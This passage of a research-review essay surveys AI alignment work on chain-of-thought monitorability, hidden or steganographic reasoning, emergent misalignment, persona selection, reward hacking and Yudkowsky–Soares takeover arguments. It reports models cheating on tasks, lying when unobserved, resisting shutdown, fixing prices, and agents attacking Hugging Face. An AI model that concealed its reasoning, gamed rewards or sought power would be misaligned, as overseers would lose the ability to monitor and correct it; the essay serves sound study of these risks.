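| New language | Express ideas more efficiently | Removing them does a lot of harm |
| Accidental habit | Nothing | Removing them does little or no harm |
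| Fresh start | Break up repetitive thinking | They come in long runs |
| Concealment | Hide reasoning from people | They are more common when someone may be checking |
| Random drift | Nothing that ordinary words couldn't do | Plain language costs no performance |
| Conflicting habits | Nothing; two learned routines interfere | They are more common on unusual questions |

The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that o3 uses odd words to conceal its reasoning. On ordinary science puzzles, it used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as people do. On puzzles about AI alignment, where it had more reason to expect scrutiny, it used the word less, at 6,943 times the human rate. A commenter suggests that a model could hide information in its choice of ordinary words. For example, choosing one of eight synonyms for "firm" in "a firm plan" could encode three bits. 1a3orn replies that those words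 already differ in meaning, and that researchers have difficulty teaching models to use hidden codes.

Random drift isn't the whole explanation either. DeepSeek's R1 tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so its developers added a reward for sticking to one, which slightly reduced its performance. The mixing may have helped, although the extra reward might instead have competed with the main one.

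Accidental habits could arise because group relative policy optimization, the algorithm described earlier, makes every token in a successful attempt more likely, including those that contributed nothing. If a useless word appeared equally often in failed attempts, the effects would cancel out in the long run. But if the word happened to follow good reasoning early in training, the model could learn to keep producing it there. Meta's developers observed something like this in a coding model. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first, but it could increase later if some attempts containing it succeeded.

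Two researchers who have read many such transcripts, one of whom worked on the scheming study, suspect that the odd words don't express any reasoning but still help a little, perhaps because each one gives the network another pass of computation. Hao and colleagues' results make this plausible. With the same gradual training, adding blank pause tokens raised the maths score from 21.6% to 24.1%.

The obvious way to test whether the odd words matter is to delete them and see if the model does worse, but a small drop would be only weak evidence that they do, because a model that has learned to reason with them may do worse simply because the text looks unfamiliar. Different words may also need different explanations. "Watchers" has a fairly consistent meaning, whereas it is hard to see what a model could express by writing "illusions" three times in a row. A commenter on *The unintelligibility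 is ours* makes a similar point about repeated words, and thinks o3's writing drifted because nothing encouraged it to stay readable.

The transcripts are good evidence that reinforcement learning by itself won't keep a model's reasoning readable, but much weaker evidence that o3 had invented a better language. This kind of drift is probably easier to reverse than a change of architecture, as R1's language reward suggests, but developers would first have to notice it and accept any resulting loss of performance.

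### Pressures for and against readable reasoning

One reason to expect more hidden reasoning is that it can take less computing power. Hao and colleagues observe that most words in a chain of thought only keep the text fluent, yet an LLM uses nearly the same amount of computing power on every word. Kahn reports studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Another reason is that hidden reasoning is harder for rivals to copy by training their own models on it.

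However, training a model to reason in vectors is hard to parallelize. When an ordinary LLM learns from a written solution, it can process all the tokens at once because every input is already known. Coconut has to compute each vector before it can begin the next. Training on n vectors takes n + 1 sequential passes, so 10,000 vectors would need 10,001. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning also generates each attempt one token at a time, but it can then process all the tokens in a finished attempt at once when updating the model.

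Human text is also a very useful starting point. Pretraining data contains many examples of people working through problems in words, and none of anyone reasoning in vectors. Alexander says this is why developers can't yet let a model loop until it has solved the whole problem. Without a gradual transition from written steps, Coconut did no better than a model that answered immediately. Models may be able to learn latent reasoning from scratch, but for now they start with human reasoning in words and learn to replace it.

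Looping is also worthwhile only up to a point. With a fixed amount of computing power, a model that uses twice as much on each token can generate only half as many. Repeating a layer gives the model more computation to apply its stored knowledge but, unlike adding a new layer, doesn't increase how much it can store. These trade-offs may lead even a company that doesn't care about safety to keep loops short.

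Developers also have practical reasons to want reasoning they can read, since it helps them find bugs in their tests and notice when a model is exploiting a flaw in its reward. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened. Winter (2026) also argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

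But a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may have higher costs than a competitor that doesn't. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, warned Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI held back, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. A voluntary preference for readable reasoning might last if reasoning in vectors saves little money, but that seems unlikely if it saves a lot.

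### How well monitoring works now

In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and many other organisations described written reasoning as a valuable but fragile opportunity to catch misbehaviour. When models cheated on a task, their reasoning had often contained explicit signs of it, such as the phrase "Let's hack". The researchers asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models, publish the results, and consider them when choosing an architecture or deciding whether to release a model.

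They also warned developers about training the reasoning to look good. A model penalised for writing about cheating might keep cheating but stop writing about it. Even a reward for brevity could remove steps that a monitor needs. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) separately from coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning behind the answer).

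OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The company called preserving the ability to monitor reasoning a core goal of its research, but said it also needed methods that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

Training, as well as architecture, can affect how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how much models can do without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write. Models that predicted text better after pretraining could solve more without a chain of thought, as could models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they wrote. Both measures are imperfect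 substitutes for measuring monitorability directly, but the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

If that is right, a model's written reasoning could stay in clear English while containing less and less of its thinking. An AGI developed from today's LLMs would probably still write some of its reasoning in human language, since that is how it would first have learned to reason. But it would need to write out its reasoning only for problems too long to solve internally, and people might also struggle to follow those problems.

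## Where the values of a future system would come from

An AGI could explain every step of its work in plain English and still work towards something that people don't want. Its reasoning would show how it pursued a goal, but usually not where the goal came from. The two main possible sources are imitation of people and training on reward, and the designs described earlier rely on them in very different proportions.

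The values that matter for predicting a system are whatever it reliably pursues or refuses across many situations, whether or not it feels anything. A single test is therefore never enough to identify them. If a coding agent never deletes a user's files while a monitor is running, it may be acting to keep the files safe or only to avoid a penalty, and nobody can tell which until the monitor is off.

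Knowing what people value is different from being motivated by it. A fraudster may understand well what his victims care about and use that understanding against them. Any AGI that dealt with people would learn what they value, because it would have to predict what they do. When an LLM correctly labels an act as cruel, that shows only that it has this knowledge. An account of the system's values must also explain why the knowledge would affect its choices.

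### Values copied from text

Part of the explanation for an LLM's values is that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, as Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2*. For example, a model trained on thousands of records in which shop assistants refund customers for faulty goods learns to predict the refund. When a developer puts it in the assistant's role, it issues one, without a separate step in which it starts caring about fairness. A different kind of agent could predict the refund equally well but keep the money when put in the same role.

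Byrnes accepts that today's LLMs are mostly not ruthless, because they imitate people and most people aren't ruthless. But human text also contains blackmailers and fictional murderers, and a model that predicts text well must be able to write their lines. Pretraining therefore lets a model express many sets of values, and something else has to determine which set it normally acts on.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an account of how this happens. All three work at Anthropic, and they credit the general idea to several earlier writers, including Byrnes. The model has two parts:

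1. In pretraining, an LLM learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems.
2. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

On this view, the LLM resembles an author. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before any post-training, was given a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. It continued the story by writing that David secretly wanted the same job and gave her a lukewarm reference. To write this, it had to represent what both characters wanted and knew. Post-training applies the same ability to a character whose lines developers reward or discourage.

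Some of the evidence comes from behaviour that no developer would have rewarded. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Researchers also started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, the stock example of a bad goal in stories about AI takeover. The researchers had practically asked for a secret goal, so the result doesn't show that Claude had one, but it suggests that the model draws on such stories when it has to supply one.

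Researchers have found similar signs inside the networks. Lu and colleagues (2025) identified a direction in models' activity that tracks how much the current character resembles the Assistant. When they pushed the activity away from the Assistant, models appeared to forget that they were AI systems. Marks and colleagues point out that the same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. This is good evidence that post-training builds on existing characters. However, Marks and colleagues acknowledge that reused features may be easier to recognise than new ones, which would make the theory look better than it is.

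### What insecure code teaches a model

Evidence that models learn whole characters comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers said that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did.

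In control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user said it was for a computer security class. Because the insecure code was the same as in the main experiment, the code alone can't explain the change.

The persona selection model explains the difference by what each example implies about the assistant who wrote it. Suppose that, before the extra training, the model gives a probability of 98% to the Assistant being a careful helper, 1% to its being careless and 1% to its being a saboteur. Suppose also that a careful helper writes flawed code unasked 1% of the time, and each of the others does so half the time. By Bayes' rule, one example lowers the probability of the careful helper to

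(0.98 × 0.01) / (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 49%

and a second lowers it to about 2%. The careless coder and the saboteur are then equally likely, since the examples can't distinguish them. If the user had asked for flawed code, all three characters would have been about equally likely to supply it, and the probabilities would hardly have moved.

Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of the comparison is too strong. But later work has found some evidence of something similar. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after such training and largely controlled the hostile behaviour. It also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Developers can now use the effect through a method called inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompts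 so that an unwanted behaviour looks like something the user requested.

In a follow-up study, Tice and colleagues (2026) increased the share of pretraining text that described AI systems behaving badly, and the finished assistant behaved worse. More descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. So a model's values can depend on what people have written about AI as well as on what they have written about themselves.

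Emergent misalignment is mixed evidence about how alien an AGI's values might be. A small amount of training on a narrow task changed the model's behaviour far outside that task, which is alarming. But the resulting character, a saboteur who boasts about enslaving humanity, has bad values of a recognisable kind, since people have been writing about villains like that for centuries.

### What could be behind the character

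A human-like character might still be a performance. Critics sometimes picture an LLM as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to serve them. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between two fictional characters, discusses a similar comparison between an LLM and an alien actress. One of them uses it to argue against the hope that imitating humans will make AI safe, but the other doesn't find it compelling.

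On the opposite view, the network is something like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program, and any goals belong to the character. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism they call a "router" learns which character to present. For example, if a company trained a model to keep users talking, the model could learn to detect when a user is losing interest and switch to a livelier character. The system as a whole would then act to keep people hooked, even though no character had that goal.

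The router is the most useful of these pictures because it shows how an unfamiliar value could arise without a hidden mind. Someone who studied each character separately would miss the value, because it would lie in how the router switches between them. Marks and colleagues expect that a simple router's goal would be predictable from its training and might stop working in very different situations.

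Outside chat, trained models mostly don't behave as if they had hidden goals. When researchers removed the usual chat formatting from a request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. This counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view, although a system with hidden goals might have no reason to act on them outside chat.

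### Would a pure imitator be safe?

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, go further than defending today's chatbots. They argue that even a very advanced AI would probably not cause human extinction if its developers trained it only to imitate people:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction.
2. An AI that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
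3. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.
4. It will therefore probably do neither.

Most objections depend on something inside the imitator developing a goal of its own. In one that Cohen and Hutter trace to Yudkowsky, a part of the system decides what to pay attention to, because good prediction requires such decisions. That part would have the goal of predicting accurately. It might try to take over the world, since doing so would give it more resources for nearly any goal.

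Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would need some reason to believe that its decisions affect the outside world. In its experience, they have only affected the calculation in progress. A good learner prefers the simplest theory that fits its experience, which here is that its decisions affect nothing else. The part could know a great deal about Earth, because that knowledge helps it predict people, without realizing that its own choices could change what happens there. Accurate prediction is also a short-term goal, which makes a long campaign for power less useful.

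The reply is persuasive for a system that only predicts, but less so for a coding agent, because reinforcement learning gives a network plenty of evidence that its outputs have effects. The third step is also weaker than it looks. An imitator copies people best in situations that people have written about, and nobody has ever been a million copies of one person working at high speed. No frontier system is a pure imitator, so the argument is more useful for identifying where danger would come from than for judging how safe current models are. Its conclusion that the danger would come from reward matches Byrnes's.

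### Measuring what models prefer

Researchers have also tried to measure models' values directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the answers. In their model, each outcome x has an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance of preferring x to y is

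P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x scores 1, y scores 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. A model that answered at random, or preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, would fit no such scores well.

Larger models had more consistent preferences, with fewer cycles, which suggests that their answers to hundreds of separate questions come from something like a single ranking. Some of the ranking was disturbing. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Presumably nobody at OpenAI intended this, and GPT-4o would very likely have said that all lives are equal if asked directly.

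An obvious weakness of the method is that it forces a choice. A person who values two lives equally but must pick one may be swayed by something trivial, and a consistent trivial bias would look like a strong value. The answers are also only words, and the preferences they express would count as values in the behavioural sense only if they also showed up in what a model does when nobody has asked for its opinion.

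A 2026 experiment on Claude comes closer to that. Marks and colleagues wrote messages in which a user promises one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, then stopped just before the result. One task was among Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourites, such as a probability puzzle, and the other was among its least favourite, such as planning to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, so it wasn't speaking as the Assistant. When heads led to the puzzle and tails to the poisoning plan, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect appeared across 50 versions, which combined five tasks of each kind with both assignments of heads and tails. Before post-training, the model gave each result a probability of about 50%.

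Post-training had evidently changed more than what the Assistant says. The Assistant's preferences may influence everything the model writes, or the network may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. A proponent of the shoggoth view could say that the network itself has acquired preferences. Under any of these explanations, the preferences in the experiment matched those of the human-like character, so it gives no evidence of a separate, alien set.

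### Byrnes's case that reward produces ruthlessness

Byrnes expects the resemblance to end when AI stops depending on imitation. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues roughly as follows:

1. An AI that invents new sciences or runs a company for years does things that it would almost never achieve by acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions.
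2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either it copies what skilled people would do, or it searches for actions that bring about the future it is aiming for.
3. Copying can't take an AI far beyond what people have already worked out.
4. A superintelligence must therefore rely mainly on the search.
5. The search will use any means that work, including deceit and violence, unless its designers build in something to prevent this.
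6. Nobody yet knows how to build that in, so a superintelligence will be ruthless by default.

Consequentialist motivation means choosing actions for the outcomes they bring about. Byrnes doesn't think it is always harmful, and is happy for ruthless programs to play chess or design chips. As evidence for the fifth step, he points to the experience of researchers who built reinforcement learners before LLMs became dominant. DeepMind collected examples in a 2020 article. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The robot turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

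Penalties have a similar problem. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for each undetected lie, and its overseers detect 10% of lies and deduct 20 points for each. Lying is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points on average, so the agent learns to be honest. But if it can recognise when nobody will check, lying in those cases is worth 1 point. An agent that lies only then earns the same reward as an honest agent when observed, and more when unobserved. Byrnes describes this as "it's bad to lie" becoming "it's bad to get caught lying".

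Human feedback doesn't remove the difficulty, because an agent might learn to influence the person who gives it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes compares the risks of too much and too little training that reshapes a system's desires to fit its reward. Too much encourages tricks like the robot's. If the training stops early, the desires depend on accidents of early experience, and it may be unclear how they apply to things the system had never encountered.

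Byrnes's argument depends mostly on its second and third steps. The third is the earlier claim about the limits of imitation. Any new theorems that survive checking will weaken that claim only if they came from something close to human reasoning. Theorems that came from heavy use of reward would fit the argument quite well.

### Why people are not ruthless, according to Byrnes

Byrnes believes that the human brain also works by reinforcement learning and planning, so he has to explain why most people aren't sociopaths. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he attributes this to a part of the brain's reward function that he calls Approval Reward. When a person and their friend Zoe are paying attention to each other, Zoe's pleasure feels good to the person and her displeasure feels bad. The same reward then begins to respond when the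 person only imagines what Zoe would think.

This differs from ordinary rewards in AI because it responds to thoughts. If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want her to notice, and to have no objection to breaking the rule when she won't. A person can feel ashamed of even planning to break a rule in private, because the disapproval comes from their own brain.

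Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain patience. He thinks someone who saves for three months to buy a car gets most of her reward immediately, as pride in a plan her friends would admire, rather than later from the car. An AI without Approval Reward could make long plans purely for their results, which people tend to find sinister in one another. It would also try to keep its goals from changing, since an agent that wants to cure cancer is more likely to succeed if it still wants to tomorrow.

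The theory plausibly explains everyday shame and pride, but the brain circuit it proposes is still a hypothesis. Byrnes says researchers don't know all the details of how the effect works in people, let alone how to reproduce it in code. An AI wouldn't grow up with a human body among other people at human speed, and he is unsure how much that matters. He thinks a solution probably exists, since humans are capable planners and can care about others.

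### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter on Byrnes's essay thinks the right selection pressure could be enough to make AI really care about people. People who seemed untrustworthy lost friends and partners, so evolution favoured those who really cared. Developers could likewise reward an AI for passing checks by equally capable AIs, and they could inspect its network and rerun the same situation many times. Faking kindness also takes effort, because the faker has to keep track of two stories.

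Byrnes answers that keeping two stories straight is easy, since people can talk about a television character and the actor who plays him in the same sentence. He thinks lying is tiring mainly for people who feel bad about it. He also argues that a ruthless agent could copy any strategy that works for a kind one, including behaving kindly when that helps it. If researchers look inside the network, he expects them to find scheming and then either get it again when they retrain or teach the system to hide it. He concedes that evolution challenges this view, since it gave people love and curiosity instead of a single-minded drive to have grandchildren. He thinks this is because evolution had no way to build such a drive, and because people don't plan well enough to benefit much from one.

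The commenter's proposal would work better with frequent, unpredictable checks, because the agent in the earlier calculation gained only from cases it could recognise as safe. This would show that good monitoring can keep behaviour acceptable, but not that the agent had acquired human values.

A different commenter questions the link between planning and ruthlessness. A planner acts on its own estimate of how good a situation is, and that estimate could depend on learned ideas such as loyalty or keeping promises. The danger is that a long search would find plans that score highly on "loyalty" only because the estimate is wrong. An agent that kept making such errors would also be bad at ordinary work, so developers will have to reduce them anyway. This gives some reason for hope, although an agent could be reliable at making money without having a reliable idea of loyalty.

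The most practical reply is to include imitation of people in the training. An AI that learned from people how to pursue difficult goals could also learn their restraint. One commenter thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an LLM-based AGI would stay nice if it were trained in good character early on and this training continued during later learning. Byrnes objects that a system that keeps learning for centuries needs some test of which new ideas are good. He expects the system to ruthlessly maximise its score on that test, and the influence of human text to shrink towards nothing.

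If a model starts with 15 trillion tokens of human text and then learns from a trillion tokens of its own experience each year, human text will still make up half the total after 15 years, but only 10% after 135. If developers reserved a tenth of the new material for character training, human text and character material together would never fall below 10% of the total. Continued character training can therefore prevent complete dilution, as the commenter says. But nobody knows whether a tenth of the data would be enough to determine how the system behaves when good character conflicts with success.

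### Thin layer or gradual replacement

Developers have greatly increased the share of reinforcement learning in LLM training since 2024, so current models are the nearest thing to a test of whether it replaces the character models learn from human text or mainly draws out abilities and attitudes they already had. If it is replacing that character, models should become harder to understand as people.

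Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect post-training to add only a thin layer. First, adapting an existing character is a simple way to satisfy the training, and neural networks tend to reuse what they have. Second, most post-training rewards behaviour that a helpful person might show. They cite one comparison of models before and after post-training, which found that under 1% of features were new. However, small models that learned to solve hard chess puzzles through fine-tuning seem to have gained abilities from scratch. The researchers' impression is that their theory predicted Claude's behaviour no worse after the large increase in post-training in 2025. They know the models well, but they work for the company that makes them and report no measurement to support that impression.

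*Alignment will happen by default. What's next* takes a similar impression further, describing today's systems as nice and somewhat naive even as developers apply more reinforcement learning. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, by contrast, Gillen now thinks he was wrong to argue that a little fine-tuning would leave an LLM close to a safe simulator of text.

Both outcomes are possible in theory, depending on the rewards and on how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If developers penalise departures from the original model's output, the best policy is

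π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the original probability of method y, r(y) is its average reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts by cheating on one task in 1,000, cheating always earns the reward, and honest work earns it half the time. The rate of cheating at the end would be:

| Penalty strength (β) | Final rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
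| None | Approaches 100% with enough training |

If honest work succeeded as often as cheating, the rate of cheating would stay at one in 1,000 even with very little penalty. A human-derived habit can therefore survive a lot of reinforcement learning if it doesn't make the system less successful, but it can disappear if it makes success much less likely.

Bad behaviour in current models is hard to trace to one source. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise a business's profits in a simulation, it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. Byrnes could see this as an early sign of ruthless pursuit of a goal, but a model playing a greedy businessman, a character it had read about many times, would behave the same way. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were also LLMs, so training on human text doesn't guarantee restraint.

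Byrnes has said what evidence would count against his view. He doesn't think the amount of computing power spent on reinforcement learning is the right measure, because pretraining could still supply most of a model's abilities. He would definitely be confused if a company used only reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, starting from random parameters, and got a capable system that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model stayed nice after its written reasoning had become unrecognisable in any language. Even o3's strangest transcripts are far from that unrecognisable, so today's well-behaved models don't refute his view.

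The present evidence fits a human-like character, altered in places by reward, better than it fits a hidden alien mind. But this evidence comes from systems that do mostly human work under fairly close supervision. Marks and colleagues expect their theory to become less reliable if developers train models on very unfamiliar tasks, such as reading industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once.

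### Sources of values in each design

Designs that use little human text would lack this starting point. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes groups LeCun's planners and Silver and Sutton's agents with his own brain-like AGI, because none would have anything like Approval Reward unless programmers put it there. He declines to predict whether LLMs would stay kind if they became much more capable, because he doesn't expect them to become that capable.

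The distances in the table are rough judgements based on what a system would steer towards, so a planner with a sensible goal could still be far from human values if it ignored everything its goal left out.

| Design | Expected source of values | Likely distance from human values |
|---|---|---|
| LLM trained mainly on human text | Characters in the text, and the one that post-training selects | Small, though the character may be a bad one |
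| LLM trained heavily by reinforcement learning | A human-like character, altered by whatever its tests reward | Small to moderate, and larger where breaking human norms earns more |
| LeCun's JEPA planner | Goals and costs that people specify, plus learned estimates of future costs | Large outside the stated goal, unless its built-in costs cover what people care about |
| Silver and Sutton's experiential agent | Measured results of its actions, adjusted by users' feedback | Moderate if it starts from human text and users keep correcting it, otherwise large |
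| Byrnes's brain-like AGI with an ordinary reward function | Reward code and the critic's learned estimates | Very large, even if it understands people well |
| Byrnes's brain-like AGI with working social drives | The same parts, with a reward for approval that responds to its own plans | Possibly small, but nobody knows how to build it |
| Chollet's program search | The examples or scoring program for each task | Hard to assess, since a bare search has no lasting goals of its own |

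## Whether unfamiliar values lead to catastrophe

Values unlike ours aren't dangerous in every system. A chess program has no goal except winning at chess, and it threatens nobody. But in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a superintelligence with strange values would kill everyone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), reconstructs their central argument in four steps:

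1. Anything like current methods will produce AIs driven by a tangle of strange motives that happened to earn high reward in training.
2. What such an AI most wants is a world that is basically worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind will get what it most wants, because it will be able to take over the world and optimise it very hard.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence this way, it will take over and create a world that is basically worthless to people.

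The reconstruction matches what Yudkowsky and Soares write. Their book covers the first step in a chapter titled "You Don't Get What You Train For" and the third in one titled "We'd Lose", according to *Resources for Chapter 4* and *Resources for Chapter 6* on the book's website. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, another page there, they write that modern AIs develop "preferences that nobody asked for and nobody wanted".

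The four steps don't cover an AI that has imperfect values but lets people correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the website why they don't expect anyone to build one that stays that way. Much of Carlsmith's disagreement with them is about this kind of AI.

### Whether training produces strange motives

Soares's favourite comparison is with evolution. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, a podcast, he points out that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, until people invented Oreos and Doritos. The small gap between what people pursued and what kept them healthy grew large once technology gave them new options. He expects the helpfulness of today's AIs to break down in a similar way.

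Carlsmith thinks AI training differs from evolution in an important way. Evolution couldn't have made our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. An LLM learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean during pretraining, before developers begin to shape its behaviour, so later training can attach motives to those concepts directly. He grants that an AI could understand honesty without caring about it, but thinks early understanding makes the concept more likely to guide what the AI does.

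When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved bizarrely in 2023, many people took it as a sign that alignment is hard. He argues that they should also count the lack of more such incidents as a sign that it is easier. Suppose someone thinks a new chatbot has a 60% chance of an embarrassing breakdown if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. A breakdown should triple their odds that alignment is hard, and a launch without one should halve them, because the chances of no breakdown are 40% and 80%.

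A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replies that Yudkowsky and Soares were already pessimistic and learned little from the bad cases either. An AI that wanted only reward would behave well for as long as it couldn't escape control, so they would expect good behaviour now anyway. That position is consistent, but their confidence then has to come from theory rather than from evidence about today's models.

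Carlsmith is open to the first premise. He thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current models would look strange if we understood them, and he finds o3's odd transcripts creepy. But he had not yet seen a model go rogue in pursuit of an especially alien goal. In the cases he knew of, models had deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task. He added that this could change quickly.

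In his essay, "human-like" motives are only motives built from human concepts. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would count as human-like if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as we do. The first premise could therefore be false of an AI with terrible values.

### Why slightly wrong values could be disastrous

The second premise is a version of an older idea called the fragility of value. On this view, if an AI optimises the future hard enough for slightly wrong values, the result will be worth almost nothing to us.

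Suppose a good world needs both happiness and freedom, and there are 100 units of resources to divide between them. Let h be the units spent on happiness and f the units spent on freedom. People value the result at √(h × f), but an AI has learned to score it as h + 0.9f. Both scores go up with more of either, so the AI's values look nearly right. The table shows what happens as the AI moves resources towards happiness, which it weights slightly more.

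| Happiness | Freedom | AI's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 95 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 96 | 49 |
| 90 | 10 | 99 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The damage to people depends on how hard the AI optimises as well as on the error in its values. It ranges from almost nothing under slight optimisation to total loss under complete optimisation. An AI that optimised only for results within the next hour, or that settled for a good enough world, might never get near the bottom row.

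Carlsmith accepts fragility for the sake of argument, though he allows that an AI might also give some weight to exactly the right values. But he notes that the usual argument for fragility would apply to people too. If small differences in values are disastrous under extreme optimisation, then one person with unlimited power could ruin the world for everyone else. This could be a reason to doubt the argument, or to worry about people as well. AIs would probably differ from us much more than we differ from one another, so the danger from them could still be greater.

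In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the new book relies less on this idea. He thinks current technology is too crude for "that kind of close miss". He expects an AI's values to be roughly right in familiar cases but far from what its developers hoped for in unfamiliar ones.

### When an AI would try to take over

An AI with strange values also needs a reason to seize power. In chapter 5 of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy. It could then always do a little better by using more matter and energy. If an AI had 50 separate drives and each had a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was would be

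1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

Carlsmith questions whether an AI would have so many drives, since training might instead leave it with a single odd idea of reward. He also points out that wanting more is not enough to make an AI attempt a takeover. For example, an AI might value leaving people in charge at 8 points, a successful takeover at 10 and a failed one at −20. An attempt would then be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 93%. If the AI also had an aversion to taking over worth 3 points, it would refuse even if success were certain.

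A superintelligence's chance of success might well be above 93%, and then only its aversion would hold it back. The third premise is therefore strongest for the most capable systems. Carlsmith's hopes rest mainly on less capable systems, whose chances of success developers could keep low by limiting what the systems can do.

He takes more seriously the possibility that companies will make AIs ambitious on purpose, because they want agents that pursue results over years. He replies that a company rarely needs an AI to care about the rest of time, and that AIs with short-term aims could still do useful work, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour. But he concedes that at least some AIs will have to pursue long-term goals, and that this gives them some incentive to seek power.

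### Sovereign and corrigible AI

Yudkowsky distinguishes two aims for alignment. One is a sovereign AI, which would want exactly what people would want on reflection, so people could let it run the future without any way to stop it. The other is a corrigible AI, which may have imperfect values but accepts correction and shutdown.

The four-step argument shows that a sovereign AI must have almost perfect values. Carlsmith agrees that current methods can't produce such an AI, and he doesn't think anyone should be trying. Even a perfect sovereign would probably take control away from people, because it could get better results than they would. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions safely and help people decide what to do next. As he understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares also consider corrigible AI a better near-term goal but expect attempts to build it to fail.

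In Carlsmith's version, the AI judges its actions directly instead of only their results. Such an AI, if it rejects lying, won't tell one lie now to prevent five later. If it values following instructions, it would follow one that led to its being shut down, even though it could follow more if it kept running. If its owner told it to build a business over ten years, it would plan ten years ahead, but only because the instruction requires it.

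Yudkowsky has argued that powerful AIs won't be like this, because an agent without one consistent set of goals wastes resources. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a penny for each swap and, after three swaps, have the original drink and three pence less. Carlsmith answers that an AI that refuses to lie needn't have circular preferences at any given moment. Even if its rules sometimes put it at a disadvantage, the loss may be too small to matter, much as perfect consistency matters less to a person's career than charm and energy.

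### The comparison with image classifiers

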